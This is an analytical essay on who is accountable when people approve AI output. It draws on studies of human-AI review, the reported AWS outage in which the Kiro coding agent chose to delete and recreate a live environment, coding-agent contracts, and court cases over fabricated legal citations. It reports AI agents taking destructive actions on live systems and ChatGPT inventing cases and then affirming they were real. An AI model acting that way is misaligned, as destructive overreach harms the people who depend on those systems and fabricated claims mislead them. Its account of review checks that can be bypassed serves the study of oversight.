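*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a check is worth the time. In its example, a complete check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 divided by 600). Researchers gave these figures to an AI model that reviewed another model's drafts. In 96% of its reviews, it either checked every line or checked nothing, and it switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. People probably change their habits less abruptly,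 but they have the same incentive. If the error rate fell from 5% to 4%, a reviewer following the 4.5% rule would stop checking, and four errors would escape in every hundred drafts instead of none.

Skipping the check makes sense for someone who bears the time lost to both checking and errors, because it replaces 27 minutes of checking with an average loss of 24 minutes. But reviewers seldom bear the whole loss from an error. If only one of the ten hours fell on the reviewer, checking would be worth their time only when more than 45% of drafts were wrong. A reviewer could therefore stop checking at an accuracy that suits them but is terrible for everyone else. This is the best argument I know for treating consequences as part of a product's safety, because the catch rate in the formula partly depends on who bears the loss.

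### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the loss for a single action, but companies often take more actions when their software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how easily a reviewer can find the remaining errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

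A single figure for expected loss also doesn't show who bears it. In recruitment, a bad hire harms the firm, while rejecting a good applicant deprives that person of a job. The firm will usually notice a bad hire but may never discover that it rejected a good applicant. Two systems with the same expected loss could therefore treat applicants very differently.

The formula also does not distinguish reversible errors from irreversible ones. A recruiter who discovers a mistaken rejection within a week can still call the applicant, but once the firm has filled the post, she may have little to offer. The cost could account for this, but it would then depend on how quickly someone discovers the error, and rare errors may take longer to discover.

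Finally, a low expected loss does not explain to an applicant why the firm rejected her. Better predictions of who will be a "high performer" would not give Walton's recruiter a reason she could defend for the rejection.

### When the AI does better alone

Dell'Acqua's results also support a stronger objection to approval, which is that it can make decisions worse. If recruiters had accepted everything the 85% system recommended, about 85% of decisions would have been correct. With their involvement, 74.4% were correct, or about 106 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. Collins concluded from this gap that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

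They can't have done this by accepting the advice without checking it. With 850 correct recommendations but only 744 correct decisions, recruiters must have overruled at least 106 correct recommendations. Even those who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time departed from its advice in about 15% of cases. The expected-loss formula omits this harm because it counts only the wrong proposals that reviewers approve. A complete account would add the loss from good proposals that they reject.

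Doctors have had a similar experience. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial on patient care tasks in which AI assistance did bring a modest improvement.

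*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large review of such comparisons. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

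Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents carried out the review, including searching for papers and extracting figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They accept that the agents may have missed or misread some studies.

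I think this evidence is strong enough to put the burden of proof on companies that require human approval. When a task has a known right answer and the AI is measurably better at it than the available reviewers, a company that requires approval should expect to lose accuracy. Affected people will bear some of that loss, so the company needs a better reason for the requirement than that having a human in the process feels safer.

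The averages leave room for exceptions. The shortfall is measured against the better performer in each experiment, which an organisation often cannot identify beforehand. The experiments also varied so much that the average predicts little about any one product. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), no worker alone was as accurate as an AI that was right 85% of the time, but all improved with its advice and some then surpassed it. When others could see how much they relied on the AI, about a quarter fewer workers surpassed it. A recruiter who worries about looking replaceable may overrule good advice for the same reason.

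Whether people using AI outperform the AI alone can also depend on the measure. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people who used AI to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. They were generally no better than the AI at identifying individual events, but when they used it to check work they had already done, they often beat it on total counts, which matter more to clinicians. People also coped better with cases unlike those the AI had learned from.

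Some legal work has benefited too. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but someone has to check that the claimant's papers meet the requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without, and that the assistant cut review time by 24% to 34%. This helps people facing a wrongful judgment, although outperforming an unaided reviewer is easier than outperforming the AI alone.

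In the 2026 review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which may be the review's most useful finding. The association could have other causes, since the experiments differed in many ways. Still, it fits the boiler firm, where the worker could have told the agent how to identify an inactive customer and let it do the searching. The experiments in these reviews mostly measure how well people and machines answer the same question, so the results may understate how much a person contributes when they have information the machine lacks.

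### Feeling responsible for the result

Even if a human approver doesn't make decisions more accurate, a company might keep one, hoping that someone who feels responsible will take more care. The design of an approval screen can undermine that feeling. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, participants saw six possible actions. An AI let some people choose from all six and limited others to four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but hardly anyone did. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a failure to judge.

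People with only one available action made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left them the correct one. They also felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from each other in how responsible they felt or how well they decided. Faas and colleagues conclude that a product can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

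An ordinary approval prompt resembles the condition with one action, because the user can only accept or refuse the proposal, and refusing may leave the work undone. If the result carries over from drones, this kind of prompt may leave users with the weakest sense of having decided anything, even though it gives the company the neatest record of consent. But participants had no real drone to lose, and a person with a job at risk might feel differently.

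Giving a command may not make people feel much in control either. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) separates the instinctive sense of having caused something from the considered judgement that one did. It found that people had no instinctive sense of having caused the results of commands they gave to a computer. Earlier research found the same when people instructed another person, so this may be true of delegation in general.

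*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the cause was unclear. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the colleague was an AI, even when they had to imagine being the employee. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the AI has less autonomy, so the human is the one who could have acted otherwise. The studies used imagined scenarios and were not preregistered.

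The two findings are compatible because Faas and colleagues varied how much choice a person had, while Nyilasy and colleagues varied who the person worked with. Someone could feel little responsibility for clicking the only available button and still be blamed more than if a human colleague had proposed the action. This would help explain Elish's moral crumple zones.

An AI adviser seems to have only a small effect on blame when an identifiable person makes the decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when the decision-maker followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly more responsibility (about 2 points) onto a human adviser than onto an AI one. They did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI.

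Feeling responsible also may not make people intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted that they were responsible while the car drove itself. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents' sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to retake control in an emergency. Telling users that they are responsible for whatever they approve may be accurate, and they may agree, but it may not make them check more carefully.

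## The Amazon outage and the contracts behind coding agents

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, went down after engineers reportedly let an AI agent change a live system. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon designs, sells to other companies and encourages its own engineers to use. Amazon was therefore the designer, the deployer and the user's employer. It blamed "user error", but public accounts do not make clear what the user had agreed to.

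### The December outage

The most detailed account comes from four people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, programs and settings on which a service runs. A system that customers used was then interrupted for 13 hours.

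The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

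The outage was small. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Some customers may have been unable to look up their costs for half a day. Amazon said that computing, storage and its hundreds of other services kept running and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon publicly disputed the Financial Times story on 20 February 2026, the day after it was published. The company said the cause was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool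 or a manual change. It also said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests, because Amazon explained why the tool was able to do the damage, while the newspaper's sources described what the tool did. The role may have been too broad, and the agent may also have chosen to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

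Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. As with Matthias's lifts, a low error rate would not determine who should be held accountable for this mistake.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about a second outage. Several anonymous employees told the newspaper about an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged the incident but said it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's public statement then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides accept that the incident happened, but the evidence that an AI tool contributed to it comes from the employees.

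### The deleted reference and the new rules

In March 2026, Amazon had a separate series of outages on its retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions of the document, and according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, CNBC also reported the deletion.

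The document was about the retail site, so the deletion is not evidence that Amazon hid anything about Kiro. Amazon also says that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. If so, the deletion may have corrected an error in the first draft. But the meeting was a forum in Bovens's sense, and removing a suspected cause from the briefing made people there less likely to ask about it.

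In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer, not the agent, made the change. Amazon said its systems had allowed a user error to have a wider effect than it should have. Keeping the wiki page current would have prevented the error with the existing model, while a more accurate model would have prevented it only by detecting that the page was outdated.

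Press reports describe three changes to Amazon's rules, and Amazon disputes one of them:

| Reported change | When | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review is mandatory for production access, meaning access to live systems | After the December outage | Confirmed |
| Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes | March 2026 | Says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false |
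| A 90-day "code safety reset" adds "controlled friction" to changes on about 335 critical retail systems | March 2026 | Reported from internal documents |

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report on the sign-off rule, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the reset. The reset does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because a rule that slows down every change to a critical system would apply to engineers whether or not they use AI.

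The rule Amazon confirms is also ambiguous. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague reviews each change to a live system, or only that a colleague approves someone's access. Reviewing access alone would have caught an overly broad role, but might not have stopped an agent with a proper role from making a bad choice.

### Access is not approval

Access determines what a person or program can do, while approval is a decision to let a particular action go ahead. An archivist may have a key to every room in the building even though nobody has agreed to let her empty one.

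Engineers could often ignore this distinction when they typed commands themselves. An engineer whose role allowed him to delete an environment still had to decide to delete it, and could later explain why. An agent that inherits his role can use every permission in it, including ones he has forgotten or would never have thought relevant to the task.

The public accounts do not establish exactly what happened in December. The engineer may have seen a request to delete the environment and approved it. In that case a person authorised the deletion, but how well the engineer understood the request is still unknown. Or the engineer may have configured Kiro beforehand to act without asking, and so authorised a broad class of actions without considering this one. The senior employee's remark about engineers not intervening suggests the latter. Amazon's point about the default setting does not settle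 the question, because it describes how Kiro behaves when nobody has changed the setting.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. Narrower permissions would have protected the service from both the person and the agent, however tired or trusting the engineer was, so narrowing access is probably a better safeguard than adding another approval prompt. But calling the outage an access problem does not explain why deletion seemed the right repair, or who, if anyone, agreed to it.

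One way to use this distinction is to give an agent broad read access and much narrower write access. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that the team running Kiro's servers uses to investigate alarms. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and in under 14 minutes the agent had written a diagnosis and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and replied with a one-sentence decision. Somarouthu works on Kiro, so this is a company's account of its own product. The engineer also relied on the agent's statement that it had ruled out the other explanations. Still, a person would have had to accept a bad diagnosis before it led to any change.

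### Who authored the deletion

The argument for holding the engineer accountable is that he or she gave Kiro the task, was closest to the work and could presumably have kept the confirmation step. Many programmers would accept this reasoning about themselves. Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the software had misidentified which parts were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it handle the changes from start to finish.

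Grigorev chose the tool, set up the laptop and decided how much to check, whereas the AWS engineer worked within arrangements that other people had made. Amazon had given AI tools the same permissions as their operators and had not required a second approval. According to Engadget, its leaders had also set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week and were closely tracking adoption. After the outage, Amazon introduced the missing peer review, which an individual engineer could not have done for the whole company. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not have that much access to live systems without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

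The tool's designer is arguably accountable too, because the designer decides which actions need a separate confirmation and could make an agent stop before deleting a live environment, even when the user has switched off other prompts. Kiro's default shows its designers had thought about confirmation. They could reply that professional users need to automate their work and that constant prompts cause approval fatigue. That is a fair defence of letting users turn off routine prompts, but a weaker one for deletions that take a service down.

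If nobody saw the deletion before it happened, it probably had no author in the full sense, because it expressed no person's judgement. But the employer is the author of the arrangement that made the deletion possible, and can be asked to justify that arrangement. Amazon's own explanation supports this. It said an employee had broader permissions than expected, and somebody at the company must have been responsible for granting them. Blaming only the engineer would make the engineer a moral crumple zone. A more accurate model might have prevented this outage by choosing a gentler repair, but narrower permissions or a colleague's review could also have prevented it.

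### What the providers' contracts require

Amazon could deal with the outage internally because it had made the tool itself. When one company buys a coding agent from another, a contract divides responsibility between them. According to Farrag and Saber, Treude's 2026 study of these contracts covered 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. It found that providers consistently give users rights to the output and make them responsible for its correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. This arrangement is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but harder to defend when an agent plans and carries out a large change.

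Farrag and Saber compared such contracts with the instructions that vendors publish. They archived 121 items, including the documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a change to a program through nine events. Someone assigns the task, and the agent plans it, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a request to add the code to the main program. Automated checks run, a reviewer examines the change, someone approves it, someone merges it into the main program, and the new version goes into use. Farrag and Saber asked up to five questions about each event.

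| Dimension | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may act? | Vendors document this more consistently than anything else |
| Execution | Who acted, and under whose name? | Copilot's agent appears as the author of its code, with the user as co-author, while Claude Code posts replies to reviewers from the user's account with a label |
| Verification | Who must check, and does anything force them to? | 15 of 18 mechanisms hold up the work until a check occurs, but 13 of those 15 are optional or can be bypassed |
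| Consequence | Whom do the terms make responsible? | The user, for output in general |
| Record | What evidence remains? | Evidence that someone acted, but not that anyone carried out the check the terms require |

The contracts and the product documentation overlap very little. Five of the nine events, including review and merging, do not appear in any of the 18 policy documents. Words for the other four appear with different meanings. For example, "assignment" refers to transferring a contract or licence. The terms require customers to check the output, but don't specify when to do so or what counts as checking.

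### The "solely responsible" clauses

Several providers use the phrase "solely responsible" in their terms, but they apply it to different things. The broadest wording for business customers in the study is in the AI terms of Sourcegraph, a maker of coding tools: "You are solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use".

GitHub replaced its terms for enterprise customers in March 2026. The new terms state, under the heading "Shared Responsibility", that "you are solely responsible for any application or agent you create" with GitHub's generative AI services. This clause covers agents that the customer builds and does not mention GitHub's own agent, which opens pull requests in the customer's projects.

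GitHub also treats individuals and large customers differently. Its terms for individual users, effective April 2026, require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched for customers with volume licences, who are the most likely to run agents on a large scale. They did not retrieve the Microsoft product terms that GitHub's agreement refers to, which may contain the duty. They also warn that general law may impose a duty that the contract leaves out.

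Of the documents in the study, only Cursor's terms, last updated on 13 August 2026, mention running code autonomously. One clause makes users responsible for evaluating any suggestion and for bearing the risks of using it. Another covers a feature that runs code without manual review and makes the user, in capitals, "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". This second clause would fit a case like the AWS outage if the engineer had switched off confirmation in a tool bought from another company. The customer would have accepted the risk of letting the agent run, even if nobody there had known about the deletion.

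In its consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. Its commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit the intended use. Replit, another maker of coding tools, disclaims responsibility for accuracy but does not expressly require anyone to check it.

### Checks that leave no record

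A customer that did carry out the verification its contract requires would have trouble proving it, because none of the collected documents describes a record that would show this. For example, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but its documented fields do not show whether the review approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days, so a company could not use the log to find out who had endorsed a change, or why, seven months after it went live.

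Some controls require a person to act. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on its agent's pull requests until someone with permission to change the code clicks a button. Its documentation advises that person to read the code first, but the button works even if they don't.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this kind of approval "ritual review", in which the reviewer's decision to accept or reject a change no longer depends on understanding it. Farrag and Saber describe their 2026 paper as an analysis of organisations with no empirical data. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it. This is close to Walton's answerability gap, with more emphasis on whether the reviewer could keep up.

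In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history. SonarSource sells a tool for scanning code, so it benefits from the impression that people check too little. In a study by Peralta and colleagues, cited by Farrag and Saber, researchers manually inspected 717 pull requests from agents. Of those that were merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. A person can read a change without leaving a trace, so these figures cannot show how often anyone read the code.

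The September 2026 version of Farrag and Saber's preprint has not been peer reviewed. They originally made eight claims that a vendor's documentation did not address some point, and later readers refuted five of them by finding relevant passages. The finding about missing records was not one of those eight, and it held up when Farrag and Saber reread the pages, but they advise readers to weigh it against that failure rate. The study did not include Kiro and covers only what vendors published, with most of the documents collected by 16 August 2026. It does not show what happens inside companies or whether the missing records have harmed anyone.

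### When the product does the approving

In the arrangements described so far, a person at least had a chance to judge the change, but Cursor documents a product that can take over that step. The customer sets approval criteria and a maximum level of risk. The product assesses each pull request and can approve those that meet both conditions. It withholds approval when another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention, and Cursor states that the product does not replace a full code review.

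Programmers have used automatic approval for years, but mostly with simple rules, such as accepting a minor update once all the tests pass. Cursor's product instead assesses the content of each change. In Walton's terms, the customer sets the standard, but no person decides whether a given change meets it. Cursor's contract still leaves the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, and the documented record does not distinguish the product's approval from a person's.

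This is legally consistent on an ordinary reading of the contract. A customer can delegate a task and remain responsible for it, even if it delegates the task to software from the company that made the code. But if a manager or court later asks why the change seemed safe, the customer can explain why it chose its risk threshold but may have nobody who can explain the approval.

The arrangement is spreading. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could allow its AI code reviewer to approve changes, an option that is off by default. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks the agent, by default, from merging a pull request that no human has approved. The automated check does not approve the change on anyone's behalf, but a person can retry the blocked merge manually.

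### The best case for the vendors

The vendors' best defence is that the customer controls what the agent can reach, what information it has, and whether its work goes live. A vendor usually cannot tell that a database holds the only copy of a customer's records, and it could not have known about the mistake on Grigorev's laptop. If vendors had to pay for every such loss, they would have to inspect their customers' systems, forbid many useful actions or charge much more. Customers can also limit access and keep backups more cheaply than a vendor can. Amazon made a version of this argument when it told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" because users configure which actions it can take.

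Vendors could also object to keeping records of verification. If a contract required users to confirm that they had read each change, many would tick the box without reading. The company would then have a record of compliance that looked like evidence of judgement. The behaviour of Anthropic's testers gives this objection some support.

The defence is strong for losses that come from bad permissions or missing backups. It is weaker where the vendor made the relevant choice, such as what a screen shows or when an agent treats deletion as a repair. It also depends on customers knowing which controls they have. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting for nine of the 15 mechanisms that pause work for a check, because at least one vendor did not state it. Amazon had built Kiro and controlled every system involved, but it still gave an employee broader permissions than it expected. A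 small firm that buys a coding agent is unlikely to manage access better.

These contracts also leave open who within the customer's organisation should answer for a mistake. The "user" in the terms is usually a company, so a clause that makes the user solely responsible does not settle whether the engineer who approved the action or the manager who set the permissions is accountable. A contract between vendor and customer does not settle what either owes to outsiders, and statutes can limit or override some of its terms.

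Farrag and Saber suggest that providers identify each mode in which their product approves work or acts without confirmation, and state what the user must do in that mode. This modest change would leave most of the liability with customers, but a company that switched on automatic approval would at least know which checks it had agreed to carry out itself.

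## Lawyers who sign documents drafted by AI

A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for its contents, even if a junior colleague or a chatbot drafted it. Since 2023, judges have applied this principle to lawyers whose filings cited court decisions that AI had invented. Lawyers call such inventions hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones.

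### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every motion or other paper submitted to a US federal court. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The lawyer must have reached this belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

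In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling that first brought AI-invented cases to wide attention, Judge Castel wrote that lawyers can make mistakes or argue positions unlikely to succeed without violating Rule 11. Citing a fake opinion violates the rule because a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule also applies after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on an argument after learning that it has no merit can violate it.

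A court can sanction any lawyer, law firm or party responsible for a violation of Rule 11, and the firm must normally share responsibility for its lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1991 that a client who signs a filing also has a personal duty to certify it and cannot delegate that duty. Sanctions range from a reprimand to a fine or the other side's legal costs, and may go no further than deterrence requires. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, according to Justia's *Rule 11*. A judge can also impose sanctions without a request, but federal courts in New York then require proof of bad faith.

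All this makes a signature a serious act in principle. But *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who had handled Mata's case from the start, was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers while Schwartz did the legal work.

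Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine", and asked it to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. When he asked for supporting cases, it made them up. He searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but still presented it to the court.

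LoDuca checked the draft for flow and grammar. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so he did not read any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them. He then signed the document, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents were true.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, and LoDuca got extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz put together excerpts from ChatGPT and wrote an affidavit in LoDuca's name, which LoDuca looked over and signed. Nobody at the firm admitted that the cases were fake until late May, almost three months after the first filing.

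Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and the firm were jointly liable. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. LoDuca's fault began when he signed without making any inquiry, which Castel treated as bad faith; a careless inquiry might have been merely unreasonable. Schwartz was at fault mostly for what he hid afterwards. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

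Castel also found that LoDuca had not written the document he signed. The invented cases expressed no one's judgement, and neither lawyer could justify them. Rule 11 does not depend on authorship, because the signature gives the court someone to question and punish. In Bovens's terms, the court was a forum with power over the lawyers, who had to answer to it under oath.

### Relying on someone else's research

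English courts reach a similar result through professional rules and their own power to discipline lawyers. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research, just as they must answer for a trainee's work.

In the first case, a trainee barrister named Sarah Forey cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI tools but later said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or lied about using AI, either of which could be contempt of court. It referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training.

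In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Al-Haroun tried to take all the blame, but Sharp held that a client's errors do not absolve the lawyer. She referred this solicitor to his regulator too.

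In the homelessness case, the court also considered the responsibility of Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre that had hired Forey. He had not routinely checked barristers' citations. After the council's lawyer warned him that the cases did not exist, he approved an evasive reply that Forey had drafted. The court referred him to his regulator over that response and over whether he had made sure that Forey was competent to do the work.

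Amadigwe's paralegal had sent the reply, so the documents made it look as if she had written it. Internal emails and call notes showed that she had only changed "I" and "me" to "we", as Amadigwe had told her to, and the court found her blameless. Without these records of who had decided what, she could easily have become a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she had not made.

### Johnson v. Dunn

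In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. Two of the firm's motions contained five false citations from ChatGPT. The firm was well resourced and had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023.

| Who | Part in the motions | What they checked | Outcome |
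|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the citations | None of the citations | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
| William Cranford, junior to Reeves | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Grammar and typing errors in the additions | Same |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Let Cranford use his name on both | Skimmed one motion and did not read the other | Same |
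| Daniel Chism, associate | His name was on one motion | Nothing | No sanction |
| Lynette Potter, lawyer | Cranford put her name on one motion by mistake | Nothing | No sanction |
| Butler Snow | Employer | Had rules requiring permission and full checks | No sanction |

Each of the three lawyers whom the court sanctioned could blame someone else. Nobody verified the citations Reeves had inserted, because Cranford did not normally check additions from his supervisors and Lunsford assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it.

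Lunsford is the clearest example of a supervisor's accountability. He did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT and did not file the motions himself, but the court found his conduct "tantamount to bad faith" because he led the team, allowed his name on its filings, and neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. He had also tried to get out of the hearing. The order cites an earlier case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers who had let a colleague sign for them and never received a copy of the motions. In Lunsford's case, the court did not hold Chism accountable, although his name also appeared, because he had no supervisory role and nothing showed that he had agreed to the use of his signature.

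Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so the court relied on its inherent power over lawyers. This helped the firm, which would normally have shared responsibility for its lawyers' violation under Rule 11. The court instead looked at the firm's own conduct and found it reasonable.

### Whether the vendor shares the blame

None of these three rulings shifts responsibility to the maker of an AI tool. Schwartz came closest to raising the issue when he gave the court screenshots of ChatGPT responses stating that *Varghese* was real and available in the main legal databases. Castel treated the screenshots as evidence about Schwartz's honesty, because Schwartz had given conflicting accounts of when and why he asked ChatGPT about the case. Castel did not consider whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

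No AI company was a party to any of the three cases, and the hearings were about the lawyers' conduct. Rule 11 lets a judge sanction lawyers, firms and parties, so a judge applying it would have no reason to fine a company that is none of these. The rulings therefore do not settle whether a lawyer or client could recover a loss from a vendor in a separate lawsuit, where terms like those of the coding tools would matter.

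### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Vaquill, a software vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. To be included, a case must have a legal decision and involve false content produced by generative AI, usually fake citations. The database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings, according to the description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

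The total includes people who represented themselves, so it is not a count of careless lawyers. Some entries also rest on inference, such as one from May 2026 in which Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied". He sells an automated reference checker based on the database, but the listed decisions are real.

The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545 on 4 June. The database gained about 5.3 entries a day from December to June and about 5.0 a day from June to October. New entries can include older decisions, so these rates only roughly track what courts were doing, but they suggest that the pace levelled off during 2026.

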